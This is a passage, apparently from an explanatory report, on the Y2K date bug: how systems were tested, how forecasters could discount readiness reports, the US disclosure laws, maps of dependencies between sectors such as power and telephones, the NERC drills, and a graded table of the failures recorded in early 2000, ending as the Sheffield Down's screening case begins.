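Owners could test how a system would handle the date change by setting its clock to a few minutes before midnight on 31 December 1999 and waiting. Unlike the precursor dates, this reproduced the trigger exactly, and owners could do it before the deadline and repeat it after each repair. Chrysler tested its assembly plant this way in 1997.

Moving the date forward on a live system is risky because payments and orders made during the test would carry false dates. Many teams used a copy instead. A man who had worked on a repair project recalled, in a comment on Quiggin's essay, that his colleagues repeatedly moved the dates forward and back in test environments while they ran payments. A copy may lack some of the live system's connections and old data, so a program could pass the test there and still fail in live use.

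Testing systems that belonged to different owners was harder. McKesson, the largest drug distributor in the United States, processed about 60,000 orders a day and placed roughly 80% of its own purchases electronically. Its vice president for systems development, Keith Mallonee, told the Senate committee that testing would take at least 60% of the company's year 2000 effort. The company planned to run its systems together under post-2000 conditions throughout 1999, and it invited its electronic trading partners to exchange test messages. Mallonee still thought the most likely causes of disruption were outside the company, in telephones, electricity, transport and smaller trading partners.

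His concern about telephones was reasonable. Several switches handle a long-distance call, and they record when it starts and ends, including the year. The Senate committee warned that switches might not work together if manufacturers repaired them in different ways. A call could then fail even if each switch had passed its own test. To find such a fault, the owners would have to set all the clocks forward at once, and the more systems they included, the closer they would come to needing to shut down the network.

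Clock-forward tests also could not reproduce a cascade of failures. Each company chose its own test day, when the power was on and the supplier's engineers were available to help. On the real night, every customer of a faulty product might call the same supplier at once. The tests could measure how likely a system was to fail, but they were much less useful for measuring how long it would take to recover when many others had failed too.

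Shared test results could have provided evidence about common-mode failures. If 20 companies ran the same program and all 20 tests failed, a forecaster would know that the failures were closely correlated. If only one failed, the cause was more likely to be specific to that company. No company could learn this from its own test alone, and few were willing to publish their results. The Senate committee found that many internet rumours of massive test failures were gross misstatements, while companies worried about their image played down real problems.

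Test results also went out of date. Gartner found that 6% of new commercial software releases were not ready for 2000, even though the versions they replaced had been. Developers had tested the earlier versions thoroughly and then stopped paying attention. So a company that passed its test in March and upgraded its software in June would have needed to test again.

In some cases the real rollover was easier to handle than the test. The management scholar Umpleby notes that some equipment was vulnerable only when the date changed, and that owners shut much of it down for the night. A test that crashed such a device had found a real fault, but one that was easy to avoid.

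### How far to revise, and when

Forecasters should have revised different parts of their forecasts at different times. The Cambridge returns justified a large change for small organisations in early 1999. Someone who had expected 15% of small British organisations to suffer a catastrophe should have cut that to a few per cent at most, or to under 10% after allowing for shared suppliers. But few people outside the university could have seen the results before December.

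For large companies, July was the first useful date and October was a better one. Suppose a forecaster began 1999 by giving a 30% chance to a bad outcome, meaning about 20 critical failures too large to hide, and otherwise expected none. If the failures are independent and an eighth of them are due by the end of June, there is only an 8% chance of seeing none by then in the bad outcome. After a first half with no such failures, the forecaster should therefore lower the 30% to about 3%. If there are still none by the end of the year, when a quarter of them are due, the estimate should be below 1%.

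The assumption that failures are independent is doubtful, because the date bug was dangerous precisely when many systems shared a fault. If the 20 failures come in four batches of five, each with its own shared cause, there is a 61% chance of a quiet first half even if the bad outcome is coming. The estimated probability of the bad outcome then falls from 30% in January to only 21% by July and 14% by the end of December. This is a smaller revision than Quiggin wanted, but a forecaster still at 30% on New Year's Eve had ignored good evidence.

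Forecasters needed to treat failures that could happen only at midnight separately. Suppose 10 of the forecaster's 30 percentage points were for midnight failures and the other 20 were for failures that would come in batches throughout 1999. A quiet 1999 would lower the total only to about 20%, and more than half of that would be for midnight failures. Only tests on the equipment could lower the midnight part. Strong test results from power companies were available by the spring of 1999, so a forecaster worried about the grid should have revised the estimate then instead of waiting for the autumn dates.

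Gartner had become more optimistic by October 1999. Marcoccio expected isolated technical failures in most regions, with most of them solved promptly, and thought 60% of companies worldwide would reach Gartner's highest level of readiness by New Year. He credited the "tremendous progress" companies had made in 1999. Much of Gartner's information about that progress came from the companies themselves.

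## Getting companies and governments to report their readiness

Most forecasts, including Gartner's, depended on readiness reports, in which organisations stated how far their own remediation had got. By February 1999 industry surveys had become the most common way to measure progress in the United States, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem compared them to letting students grade their own tests. The committee could not see the results of many of these surveys.

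### Why organisations kept quiet

Companies that disclosed very little mostly said they feared lawsuits or losing ground to competitors. If a pump maker wrote to a customer in 1998 that its pumps were ready and one failed in 2000, the customer's lawyer could quote the letter. If the maker wrote that it had found a fault, the lawyer could argue that it had known about the problem all along. Some people projected more than $1 trillion in litigation, over three times Jones's figure for the world. Even companies that doubted that projection could have reason to let lawyers edit their letters.

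A company that admitted to being six months behind might also lose customers to a rival that was just as late but said nothing. Competitors who wanted to compare test results had to worry about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rival firms.

At Cambridge, Ross Anderson saw departments write to their suppliers and get back what he called letters of comfort. A typical supplier wrote that it believed its systems were compliant, but would give no absolute assurance and depended on electricity and telephones like everyone else. A careful lawyer would recommend the same letter whether or not the product worked, so departments learned almost nothing from these replies.

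Britain's hospitals all sent similar letters to the same equipment makers. If 300 hospitals each wrote to 100 makers, they would send 30,000 letters, while a central office could ask the same questions in 100. The Medical Devices Agency, the government body responsible for the safety of medical equipment, was the obvious candidate to run such an office, but in 1997 it refused to set up a clearing house. It said it could not verify information on so many models and variants, and that it would be irresponsible "to disseminate unverified claims that particular models are year 2000 compliant".

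Anderson called this a "shocking evasion of responsibility". The agency had a real difficulty, since two units with the same model number could contain different chips. But its refusal left each hospital to rely on the same unverified claims, without knowing whether another hospital had tested the device. Anderson had heard from Dutch doctors about much earlier and more thorough tests in the Netherlands, and a clearing house could have passed on the results. The US Food and Drug Administration ran a website that listed medical devices and linked to the makers' statements, according to the Senate committee's final report. British officials could have done the same without vouching for those statements.

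### Councils and conferences

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998, with Koskinen in charge. The council dealt with federal systems and services that federal agencies shared with the states. It also had to encourage businesses and foreign governments to act, according to The IT Law Wiki.

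The Senate committee thought there was too little time to regulate the whole economy. The council instead set up more than 20 sector groups, each chaired by a federal agency and including trade associations. The Department of Energy worked with the North American Electric Reliability Council on power and with the American Petroleum Institute on oil, while the Department of Transportation worked with the airlines' association. Trade associations collected information from their members and told the public how their industries were doing. On the night of the rollover, the groups served as the reporting network for the government's monitoring centre.

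A company could give its industry association bad news without being named in a newspaper, and no company wanted to be the last in its industry to finish. But forecasters often saw only totals. The North American Electric Reliability Council reported that about half of America's 3,200 electric utilities had finished their repairs by December 1998. Nobody could tell from that figure whether the other half were mostly small rural utilities or included some that were essential to the grid.

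GAO wanted stronger evidence of readiness than reports. It recommended that the council's chairman put a lead agency in charge of testing each of the most important government services from end to end, with an independent check on the tests.

Anderson, a critic of the British government's effort, complained that ministers kept passing responsibility around. After the 1997 election it went to a junior minister whose main job was small business, and in 1998 to the Leader of the House of Commons, who had hardly any civil servants to help her. When Action 2000, a semi-independent government agency, tried to advise people to stockpile a few weeks' supplies, government press officers immediately overruled it. Umpleby notes that American agencies had long told citizens to prepare for three days to two weeks of disruption in a natural disaster, but in early 1999 they recommended only three days for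 the date bug. Officials in both countries feared public panic, so their advice was poor evidence of what they expected to happen.

About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the bug, in December 1998. Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of them had not been sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all had begun a serious national effort by then.

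The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened between the two meetings. According to its final report (2000), it sent bulletins about every ten days to more than 400 people and organised 45 conferences. The report also describes a partnership in finance between the Joint Year 2000 Council, a body of national regulators, and Global 2000, a group of financial institutions. Countries that started late gained the most from this exchange of information because they did not have to repeat others' tests of power plants and telephone systems.

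### What the two Acts changed

Clinton's officials sent Congress a bill in July 1998 to protect companies that shared information in good faith, as Burton, in *Year 2000 Readiness Disclosure Act*, describes. Congress passed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) that October. It made these main changes:

- If a company labelled a written statement as a year 2000 readiness disclosure, private plaintiffs generally could not use it in court to prove that what the company had written was true. A judge could lift this protection in cases of bad faith or fraud.
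- Anyone who sued over a false statement had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead, or was reckless about its accuracy.
- People who passed on someone else's statement had similar protection if they made clear that they had not verified it or were not its source.
- Until July 2001, competitors could cooperate on repairs and exchange information about them without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts.
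- Federal agencies could ask for information in confidence. They could not then release it to the public or use it in a civil lawsuit.

American law protected those who passed on other people's statements, so a clearing house could publish a manufacturer's claim with a note that it was unchecked. This dealt with much of the Medical Devices Agency's worry, but only where American law applied.

The Act also lowered the legal risk of careless optimism. A manager who hoped to finish by June but hadn't checked very hard could announce that date with little fear of liability, unless a plaintiff could show recklessness. Forecasters should therefore have expected more statements after October 1998 without trusting each one more. The confidential answers helped only federal agencies.

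It is hard to tell how much the Act achieved. Four months after it passed, the Senate committee still found companies reluctant to cooperate. A year later the committee gave the Act some of the credit for information sharing, but the committee's chairman, Senator Bennett, had introduced the Senate version of the Act. Companies also had more good news to report as the deadline approached, and would probably have published more of it without the Act.

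The Y2K Act of July 1999 mainly dealt with lawsuits over failures. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §6601*, Congress wanted companies to spend their time on repairs and to try negotiation or mediation before going to court. The text on congress.wiki shows that a plaintiff could not win damages solely because the defendant had controlled the failed system, and that the 1998 protections applied to every lawsuit the Act covered. The Act may have made some suppliers more willing to admit a fault and help fix it, but it became law less than six months before the deadline, too late to improve most of the reports forecasters were using.

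### What companies had to tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, could demand information from companies that sold shares to the public. Its staff found that only 10% of annual reports filed in early 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", according to the SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998). The share was 25% in quarterly reports filed after the staff issued guidance that October, and 70% in annual reports filed after they strengthened it in January 1998.

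Many of these companies wrote very little. ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1998) gives results from the SEC's survey of company reports, in which 9% of companies were about to start assessing their systems, 56% were still doing so, 27% had finished and 8% did not say. ESJ concluded that 73% had not begun to repair any code. It counted the companies that did not say, and assumed that no company was repairing one system while still assessing another. It also left out companies that had finished their assessment but not started repairs. The true share could have been higher or lower.

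In August 1998 the SEC issued formal guidance that required a company to discuss the bug if it had not finished its assessment, or if the bug's effects would be material "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences". A bank 90% of the way through its repairs could not stay silent just because it expected to finish. The SEC wanted companies to cover their progress, costs, risks and contingency plans, and to include embedded systems, which few companies had mentioned. Companies also had to describe their most reasonably likely worst case.

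In November, the SEC clarified some of this in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Statement of the Commission* (1998). A company did not have to discuss a failure of the power grid unless it learned that one was reasonably likely. If its only supplier of a part refused to say whether the part was ready, the company had to tell investors. The SEC declined to point to an example of good disclosure, partly because other companies might copy the wording.

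Under the rules, a company had to assume that an important supplier would not be ready unless the supplier had given a written assurance, but that assurance might be no better than the letters Anderson collected. Hundreds of companies could also rely on an assurance from the same telephone company, and if it was wrong, all their reports would be too optimistic. Because reports can share a fault, as computers can, 500 optimistic filings may contain far fewer than 500 independent pieces of evidence.

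The 1998 Act did not protect statements in SEC filings in lawsuits under the securities laws. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Law Bulletin* reports that investors had already brought several suits over allegedly misleading disclosures. By August 1999 few companies were ignoring the problem entirely, and most were beginning to discuss it and give timetables and costs, according to IR Impact's *Countdown continues* (1999).

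Stockbrokers had to report their readiness on special forms. According to an SEC fact sheet, 86% of broker-dealers reported in April 1999 that they had nearly finished carrying out their plans, as did 70% of transfer agents, the firms that keep records of who owns shares. The SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' own regulatory body also examined the 38 largest broker-dealers, according to the House Commerce Committee Democrats' *Dingell Releases Final SEC Y2K Response* (1999). But the largest firms had the most money to spend on repairs, so good results from them would not have shown that small firms' forms were accurate.

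### How reports went wrong

A consultant told Umpleby that a manager with ten systems to repair might sign a contract for work on six of them and tell his superior that 60% of the repairs were done, although nobody had started. Consultants also found that assessments were more pessimistic further down an organisation, so a chief executive's statement to investors was likely to be more hopeful than the programmers' view.

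Some managers had an incentive to let the problem look worse than they believed it was. The manager of a large British project told Umpleby that he expected the effects to be small but did not tell senior managers, because he needed their support to get changes made. The Cambridge returns also included plain mistakes. One department listed two spectrophotometers of the same model on one page, one as compliant and the other as awaiting a call from the manufacturer.

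Reports also went out of date while people were checking and approving them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that the information in public reports was usually weeks or months old. This delay made organisations look less ready than they were, especially at the end of 1999, when the last repairs took priority over paperwork. The Senate committee thought this was one reason outsiders had been too pessimistic about other countries.

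Another reason was that outsiders knew little about how automated those countries were. Anderson helped persuade the British Foreign Office to have its diplomats survey awareness of the bug abroad. But a government unaware of the bug could be running a telephone network with few computers in it. A report that a country had repaired 30% of its systems is hard to interpret without knowing what the other 70% did.

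The Cooperation Center disagreed with critics of self-reporting, saying that national coordinators had almost always predicted the outcome better than outside organisations because they knew more and expected the public to hold them responsible. The Finnish gas company, for example, depended entirely on Russian gas and correctly dismissed fears about the supply. But the Center had worked through these coordinators and let them review its report. Nearly every country also had a quiet New Year, so predicting "no serious trouble" everywhere without reading any reports would have worked just as well. The record is good evidence that outsiders were too gloomy, but weak evidence that the coordinators' reports distinguished prepared countries from unprepared ones.

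### Discounting a readiness report

To judge an organisation's claim to be ready, a forecaster should first ask how often an unready organisation would have made the same claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all suppliers are ready and 95% of those send a letter saying so. If 90% of the unready suppliers would send the same letter, receiving one raises the chance that a supplier is ready from 50% to only 51%. If examiners check the claims, and only 20% of unready suppliers still claim to be ready, the chance rises to 83%. This is why a compulsory form backed by examiners deserved more weight than a letter.

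The next step is to find out what "ready" means. GAO's *SEC Year 2000 Report* (1998) criticized the SEC's 1997 report to Congress for omitting details such as which systems were critical, how far work on them had progressed, and how long each phase would take. Those details matter because the late phases are long. McKesson expected testing to take at least 60% of its effort, so a similar company that had repaired all its code but tested none of it would have done at most 40% of the work.

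Then the forecaster has to allow for delay, which pushes the estimate the other way. Suppose a company announces in late September that 60% of its systems were ready at the end of June, and it has been finishing another 5% each month. By the end of September it should claim 75%. If a fifth of the systems it calls ready have only a signed contract, the real figure is

(60 + 3 × 5) × 0.8 = 60%

The two corrections cancel out here, but the allowance for delay should be larger for a country that started late, because repairs were getting faster. The Cooperation Center says that people in 1996 expected the cost of repairing a line of code to rise above $4 by 1998, but better tools cut it to a few cents.

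Bad news about readiness was usually more credible than good news, since a company had little to gain by telling investors that it was late. The exception was a report to someone who controlled the budget, because a department could exaggerate its problems to get more money.

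## Mapping which sectors depend on which

Even an accurate readiness report covers only one organisation. In early 1999 a forecaster might have known that a bank was ready and that its power company was six months behind schedule, but not whether the bank could open if the power failed. Answering that question requires a dependency map, a record of which sectors or systems need which others to work.

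Making a map takes five steps:

1. Name the services that have to keep running.
2. List the inputs each one needs.
3. Look for inputs that many services share.
4. Estimate how long each service lasts without each input.
5. Plan a substitute for when that time runs out.

A British medical practice that Anderson advised went through much the same steps on a small scale. Its staff searched their records for patients whose lives depended on particular supplies, and found five on home dialysis, a dozen who needed oxygen, and more than 40 diabetics who needed insulin. Dialysis machines need electricity, so in a long power cut those patients would probably have had to go to hospital. Most of the others needed regular deliveries. Insulin keeps for only about a month outside a fridge, but most of the other drugs keep much longer, so the practice began prescribing 90 days' supply instead of 30.

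Anderson saw that tripling prescriptions would work for one medical practice but not if every practice did it. The country would soon have run out of drugs, and patients who went short would all have turned to the same hospitals. Substitutes therefore belong on the map too, since many users can depend on the same one.

### What the sectors knew about each other

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem did the first two steps for the United States in its report of February 1999, which assessed utilities, health care, telecommunications, transport, finance, government and general business. It put electricity first because every other sector named power as its main worry. It then listed what the power industry needed from other industries. Telecommunications came first, because control centres use telephone, microwave, radio and satellite links to run distant equipment.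 Power companies told Anderson the same thing. The industry also needed gas and oil pipelines, and railways to carry the coal that produced 51% of the country's electricity.

Most of the committee's ratings described each sector on its own. For example, the committee reported that 95% of banks, thrifts and credit unions had satisfactory ratings from regulators, but even a bank with perfect software depends on telephone service. When the committee's staff surveyed ten large electricity, gas and oil companies in 1998, all ten expected to finish their repairs on time, but none could give the status of its suppliers and none had completed its contingency plans.

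Industries later began to check the sectors they relied on. The Senate committee noted in its final report that the telecommunications industry was assessing the power industry, banks were assessing telecommunications, and the power industry was assessing both. Once industries published reports on each other, the committee wrote, it became clear that looking only inward was self-defeating.

A bank that would lose money if the telephones failed had more reason to be sceptical than the telephone company did, so cross-assessment was stronger evidence than self-reporting. But the bank had to get most of its facts from the telephone company, and would probably have missed any fault the company had overlooked.

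### Two hundred ways to delay a flight

Anderson reports Martyn Thomas's point that the volume of European air traffic depended on more than 200 systems besides air traffic control, including fuel pipelines, spare parts, ticketing, baggage handling and customs clearance. A failure in any of them was likely to reduce the number of flights. Anderson concluded that the danger was greatest where a supply chain was very long, as in energy, or very broad, as in aviation.

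If each of 200 systems had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But the expected number of failures would be only two, and people could work around some of them. Customs officers, for example, can stamp paper forms for a few days. If only ten of the 200 systems could stop flights and had no substitute, the chance of at least one of those ten failing would be about 10%. A forecaster who doesn't check which systems are critical and which have substitutes will report the 87%.

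Broad lists also leave things out. Heathrow's managers knew that the airport couldn't stay open without its lifts, but an aviation expert listing what aircraft need might not have thought of lifts.

### A map of four services

The map below covers power, telecommunications, banking and fuel deliveries. The times are invented, and the map leaves out many real inputs, but it is enough to show how failures spread.

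| Service | How long it lasts without each input |
|---|---|
| Power | 6 hours without telecommunications, 30 days without fuel |
| Telecommunications | No time at all without power |
| Banking | 2 hours without telecommunications, 48 hours without power |
| Fuel deliveries | No time at all without power, 24 hours without telecommunications, 7 days without banking |

If input j stops at time F(j), and service i can last b(i, j) hours without it, then i stops at

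F(i) = the smallest of F(j) + b(i, j) over all its inputs j,

unless j comes back before the reserve runs out. A service with a date fault of its own stops at time 0.

Suppose a date fault stops the telephones at midnight and engineers need 12 hours to fix it. Suppose also that a power company needs six hours to restart after an outage and can't restart without communications.

| Version of the map | Telecommunications out | Banking out | Power out | Fuel deliveries out |
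|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power does not need telecommunications | Hours 0–12 | Hours 2–12 | Never | Never |
| Power needs telecommunications, as in the map | From hour 0, no end | From hour 2, no end | From hour 6, no end | From hour 6, no end |
| The same, with two days of generator fuel at telephone exchanges | Hours 0–12 | Hours 2–12 | Hours 6–18 | Hours 6–18 |
| The same, with a day of backup radio at power companies instead | Hours 0–12 | Hours 2–12 | Never | Never |

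The second row is much worse than the first because power and telephones depend on each other. Power fails at hour 6 for lack of telephones. At hour 12 the telephone engineers finish their repair, but the exchanges have no electricity, and the power company can't restart without the exchanges. The 12-hour fault becomes an outage that lasts until somebody brings in another source of power or telephone service.

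The loop has a smaller effect on how often power fails. If power and telecommunications each have an independent 1% chance of a serious fault of their own, the loop raises the chance of losing power from 1% to about 2%. Most of the harm comes from the length of the outage, so a forecaster who looked only at probabilities would miss it.

Two days of fuel breaks the loop because the exchanges can run on generators as soon as engineers have repaired them. The radio works even better in this case because the power never goes off. If the first fault is in the power system and takes 12 hours to repair, the fuel matters more, because the exchanges keep working throughout and the power is back by hour 18.

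But the exchanges' fuel lasts only two days. If the power company needs 60 hours to fix a fault, the exchanges fail at hour 48, and the depots that could refill their tanks will have been out of action since hour 0 because their pumps need electricity. Giving one depot its own generator would solve this, but larger tanks might not. Anderson writes that disaster planners usually advised keeping two days' fuel because they thought only the collapse of civilisation would keep the power off for longer. Then Auckland had a six-week power cut. Most emergency generators are not built to run continuously for more than a few days, and businesses that relied on them throughout the cut typically wore out several.

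### Shared triggers and spreading failures

A cascade spreads along the map's links between services, whereas a common-mode trigger stops several services at time 0, regardless of the links. One way to tell them apart is to delete all the links and see which services still fail. In the example, only the telephones would, so the other failures came from a cascade.

Cascades and shared faults need different remedies. Reserve fuel and backup radios delay a cascade, perhaps long enough for repairs. They do not help a power station whose own controls have the date fault, and a backup generator cannot serve as a reserve if its controller is faulty. The remedy for shared faults is to find and repair them before the date.

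Forecasts often failed to distinguish a system's own date faults from failures that spread to it from other systems. The Senate committee wrote that potential problems "increase exponentially" as one examines the layers of systems behind everyday life. More layers mean more places for a date fault and more routes for a failure to spread, but each layer may also have reserves that stop the spread. The committee's example of a cascade was a power plant that goes down in Maine and affects the supply in Florida. In that case, an outage in Florida would not be evidence of a date fault there.

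The worst cases combine control failures with utility failures. Gerald Poje of the US Chemical Safety Board told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works (1999) that the board had received no reports of a single chip or software failure that could by itself cause a catastrophic chemical accident. It was unclear what would happen if several control systems failed, or if controls and utilities failed together. If a plant has a 1% chance of losing power and an independent 1% chance of a control fault, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If one trigger causes both, the chance could be as high as 1%. Across the 66,000 American sites handling dangerous chemicals, about seven would be expected to have both failures in the first case and as many as 660 in the second.

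When one cause disrupts many companies at once, backup reserves can also run out, because the companies will need the same engineers. A 12-hour repair may then take 60 hours, longer than two days of fuel will last.

### The electricity drills

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) surveyed the power industry's progress for the government. The 44% completion rate from its November 1998 survey was an average across utilities, according to GAO, which had not checked the figures. The Senate committee's statement that about half of all utilities had finished by December is hard to reconcile with that rate, because the average would then have been at least 50%. The committee may have mistaken an average for a share of companies. Among the companies that ran the main grid, 46% expected to miss the industry's June 1999 target.

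NERC's *The Electric Utility Industry is Y2k Ready* (1999) reported that more than 99% of critical elements were ready by August 1999. Fewer than 3% of mission-critical components had turned out to have any date problem.

These figures covered the industry's own equipment. NERC held two drills to find out how the industry would cope without telephones. About 200 major utilities in the United States and Canada took part in the first, on 8 and 9 April 1999, according to American Electric Power (AEP). AEP's operators pretended to have lost part of their telephone, microwave and fibre-optic links, and staff at power plants, substations and dispatching centres switched to backup voice systems.

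NERC called the drill a success and said that no customer had been affected, which was to be expected, since the plan was to leave the power system's normal operation alone. The list of faults was more useful. Donelan (1999), in *Testing backup communication systems between operators*, passed it on to a mailing list for the engineers who run internet networks:

- Some emergency telephone numbers were wrong.
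- Some radio antennas were in the wrong places.
- Staff needed training on backup systems, some of which were new.
- Some transmissions were noisy, and a "small number" of backup systems did not work.
- The backup channels became congested, so utilities needed to agree whose messages went first.

A utility could have found most of these problems on its own, but congestion appears only when everyone uses the backup at once, as they would have in a real failure. Donelan then asked the network engineers whether they had any backup system for contacting each other. The power industry had tested its side of the loop, and he evidently doubted that the network engineers had tested theirs.

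The second drill, on the night of 8 September, was close to a full rehearsal for New Year's Eve. *Passing the Y2K Test*, in Kentucky Living, reports that utilities across the country had staff standing by from 10 p.m. to 2 a.m. and simulated a failure of their main communications. Mark Linsberg, who led the year 2000 project at a Kentucky power cooperative, called it "a pretty boring night". AEP still found minor problems, some in communications, and planned to fix them by the end of December.

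Both drills were good evidence that operators could talk to each other for a few hours without their usual links. They were weaker evidence about an outage of several days, because the power stayed on and nobody had to refuel a generator.

### Did the maps ignore slack?

Maps like these may have exaggerated the danger somewhat because they left out manual working and spare capacity. The committee wrote that "without electric power little else will work", which assumes that dependent sectors had no reserves. Coal heaps and batteries existed before the maps did, and many offices could go back to paper. The committee also found that many countries had started so late that they could only make contingency plans, and that these plans worked better than expected. Those countries can't have had time for very detailed maps.

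The reply is that mapping made slack usable that had existed only on paper. In the autumn of 1998 only 13% of the electricity companies NERC surveyed had plans for a shortage or surplus of generating capacity. By the following August, NERC and its ten regional councils had reviewed the industry's contingency plans, and utilities had arranged extra staff for the New Year weekend. The April drill is the best evidence, since a forecaster who had assumed that utilities could fall back on radio would have been relying on wrong numbers and untrained staff.

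The objection applies to forecasts that stopped at the third step but not to mapping itself, because a map with realistic times on its links already includes the slack.

Planners also had to check that their plans would not create new dependencies between sectors. Poje advised chemical plants that meant to shut down over New Year to tell their electricity suppliers first. Grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, so suddenly losing many large customers could cause trouble. Anderson worried about a British scheme that let officials cut off ordinary telephone lines in an emergency. Officials meant the scheme to keep order, but it would eventually have made utilities fail because they needed the telephones.

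### What later policy kept

President Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 63, on protecting infrastructure, in May 1998, and a national plan followed in January 2000. Both dealt mainly with attacks on computers. The Senate committee recommended keeping the partnerships between industries and federal agencies that had formed around the date bug. It also reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the states were considering further use of the system for reporting infrastructure failures. But it found that responsibility was scattered, with the money spread over 15 agencies under nine congressional committees.

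The power industry kept running drills after Y2K, but its rules changed only after a real cascading failure. NERC was a voluntary body in 1999. After the August 2003 blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described a new framework of mandatory reliability standards. Utilities now rehearse attacks and other emergencies in a regular exercise called GridEx. S&P Global reported in 2020 that the latest GridEx had led to a recommendation that companies consider sharing stocks of critical components. At the same time, critics were warning that a plan to open a radio band to unlicensed users could interfere with utilities' own communications.

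## Recording what failed after 1 January 2000

Nobody could judge the forecasts of Gartner, Yardeni or Anderson without a record of what had failed. The Information Coordination Center, which served the White House's year 2000 council, was the main body collecting this information in the United States. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem puts the center's staff at 175 to 200, drawn from federal agencies and contractors. According to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), they worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January.

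The American centre rated every sector green at the start, and contributors reported only incidents that might change the rating to yellow, for caution, or red, for significant disruption. A sector could therefore stay green even if staff had fixed or worked around many faults, or if nobody had checked it. On the night, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Bug Watchers Scan Globe, Report All Systems Go* described "a sea of green", with no country rated yellow or red.

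The International Y2K Cooperation Center asked countries to report whether or not anything had gone wrong, and 159 took part. National coordinators filled in a standard form, and a website showed the results in colour codes. One aim was to prevent panic and rumour, according to *Website to detail world's progress into Year 2000*. This was reasonable, but it gave coordinators little reason to mention small faults.

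The timing of the reports was also a problem. By the evening of 4 January, 142 countries had reported, but only 74 had sent or updated a report since people returned to work, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2000). New Year's Day was a Saturday, so nearly half the reports covered only a holiday weekend.

Official recording also ended early. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February, the international centre planned to close on 1 March, and the White House council closed at the end of March. All three lasted until the leap day, when Louisiana's system for checking who qualified for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rejected the date and was down for about ten hours. But Gartner had expected problems to peak in the middle of 2000. Neumann kept collecting cases, including Norwegian trains that stopped on 31 December 2000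 and 7-Eleven shops that could not process cards from 1 January 2001.

### A severity scale

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) divides federal errors into minor and significant. A significant error degraded a service, or would have if nobody had corrected it. This puts a late payment in the same class as a failed safety system. A finer scale can sort failures by their worst actual effect on people.

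| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Cosmetic | A wrong date appears and work goes on as before |
| Workaround | A system stops or gives wrong results, but staff keep the service going |
| Loss of service | People go without something or are wrongly charged, and someone later puts it right |
| Lost protection | A system that guards against danger stops or is degraded, and nobody is known to have been hurt |
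| Lasting harm | Someone is injured, or loses something that nobody can restore |
| National disruption | An essential service fails across much of a country for more than 48 hours |

Each failure goes at the most serious level whose test it meets. The 48-hour threshold comes from Ross Anderson's description of serious national disruption. Duration and the number of people affected need their own columns, because combining everything in one number would repeat the fault in the Washington group's scale.

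| Failure | What broke | How long | Who was affected | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty screening in Sheffield | Software that worked out pregnant women's ages | 4 January to 24 May | About 150 women | Lasting harm |
| US spy satellites | The ground station that processed their data | No data for 2.5 hours, full service on 3 January | Intelligence staff, who used backups | Lost protection |
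| Wind-shear warnings at eight US sites | The alert system, which showed an error and stopped | About 2 hours | No flights, though severe weather could have changed that | Lost protection |
| Emergency calls in Putnam County, Florida | The link giving the caller's name and number | Intermittent | No reported injuries | Lost protection |
| British card terminals | About 20,000 Racal machines supplied by the bank HSBC | From late December, end not recorded | Shops, which claimed $5 million in lost sales | Loss of service |
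| Double-billing on American cards | CyberCash payment software in shops | Until the shop installed a free upgrade | Cardholders, some charged again every day | Loss of service |
| Medicare payments | A bank's electronic transfers | 1 day | Health care providers owed $50 million | Loss of service |
| Heating in Russia's far east | A boiler pump | Not recorded | 8,900 people | Loss of service |
| Navajo Nation police dispatch | Seven of eight servers | Until 19 January | Dispatchers, who worked by hand | Workaround |
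| Two Spanish nuclear stations | Non-critical computers | Not recorded | Plant staff | Workaround |
| Hong Kong Futures Exchange | Options pricing | Not recorded | Not recorded | Workaround or loss of service |

The cosmetic level would have by far the most entries, including the birth certificates in England that gave the year as 1900. No case in the record clearly meets the test for national disruption.

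Some of these entries are less certain than they look in a table. The Pentagon said its backup procedures met its high-priority needs, but according to Neumann's list, data from five satellites slowed to a trickle for several days. Both accounts may be right if the high-priority needs were modest. Neumann and Thomas attribute the failure to a mistake in preventive work, so an unrepaired date was not the direct cause.

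The card terminals failed before the new year because they looked four working days ahead when they processed a payment. Anyone who counted failures only from 1 January would have missed them.

The Senate committee's summary lists an "outage" at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange, but its appendix lists wrong calculations in the system that priced options. A halt in trading is a very different problem from a mispriced contract. Without a duration or the number of traders affected, we can't judge more exactly how serious the failure was.

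Three other emergency-call faults in the committee's appendix are hard to use. The system in Charlotte, North Carolina, broke down on 29 December during year 2000 testing. Minneapolis's system failed for several hours on 30 January because of an upgrade, and the entry for Orange County, Florida, lists only "problems".

Accounts of the failures at nuclear plants conflict. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Senate committee lists faults at seven American, two Spanish and about three Japanese plants, with no shutdowns, and a system failure at a Ukrainian plant that cut power generation by 45%. That makes about 13 plants, so one of Thomas's sources may have counted plants with faults as shutdowns. The Ukrainian case is the most serious, but the committee gives neither its cause nor its length.

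### The screening errors in Sheffield

The worst well-documented harm came from a laboratory at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield that screened pregnancies for Down's syndrome. The risk rises with the mother's age, and from January 2000 the software got the ages wrong. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* summarizes the main findings of the official 112-page report, which was overseen by Lindsey Davies, the regional director of public health.

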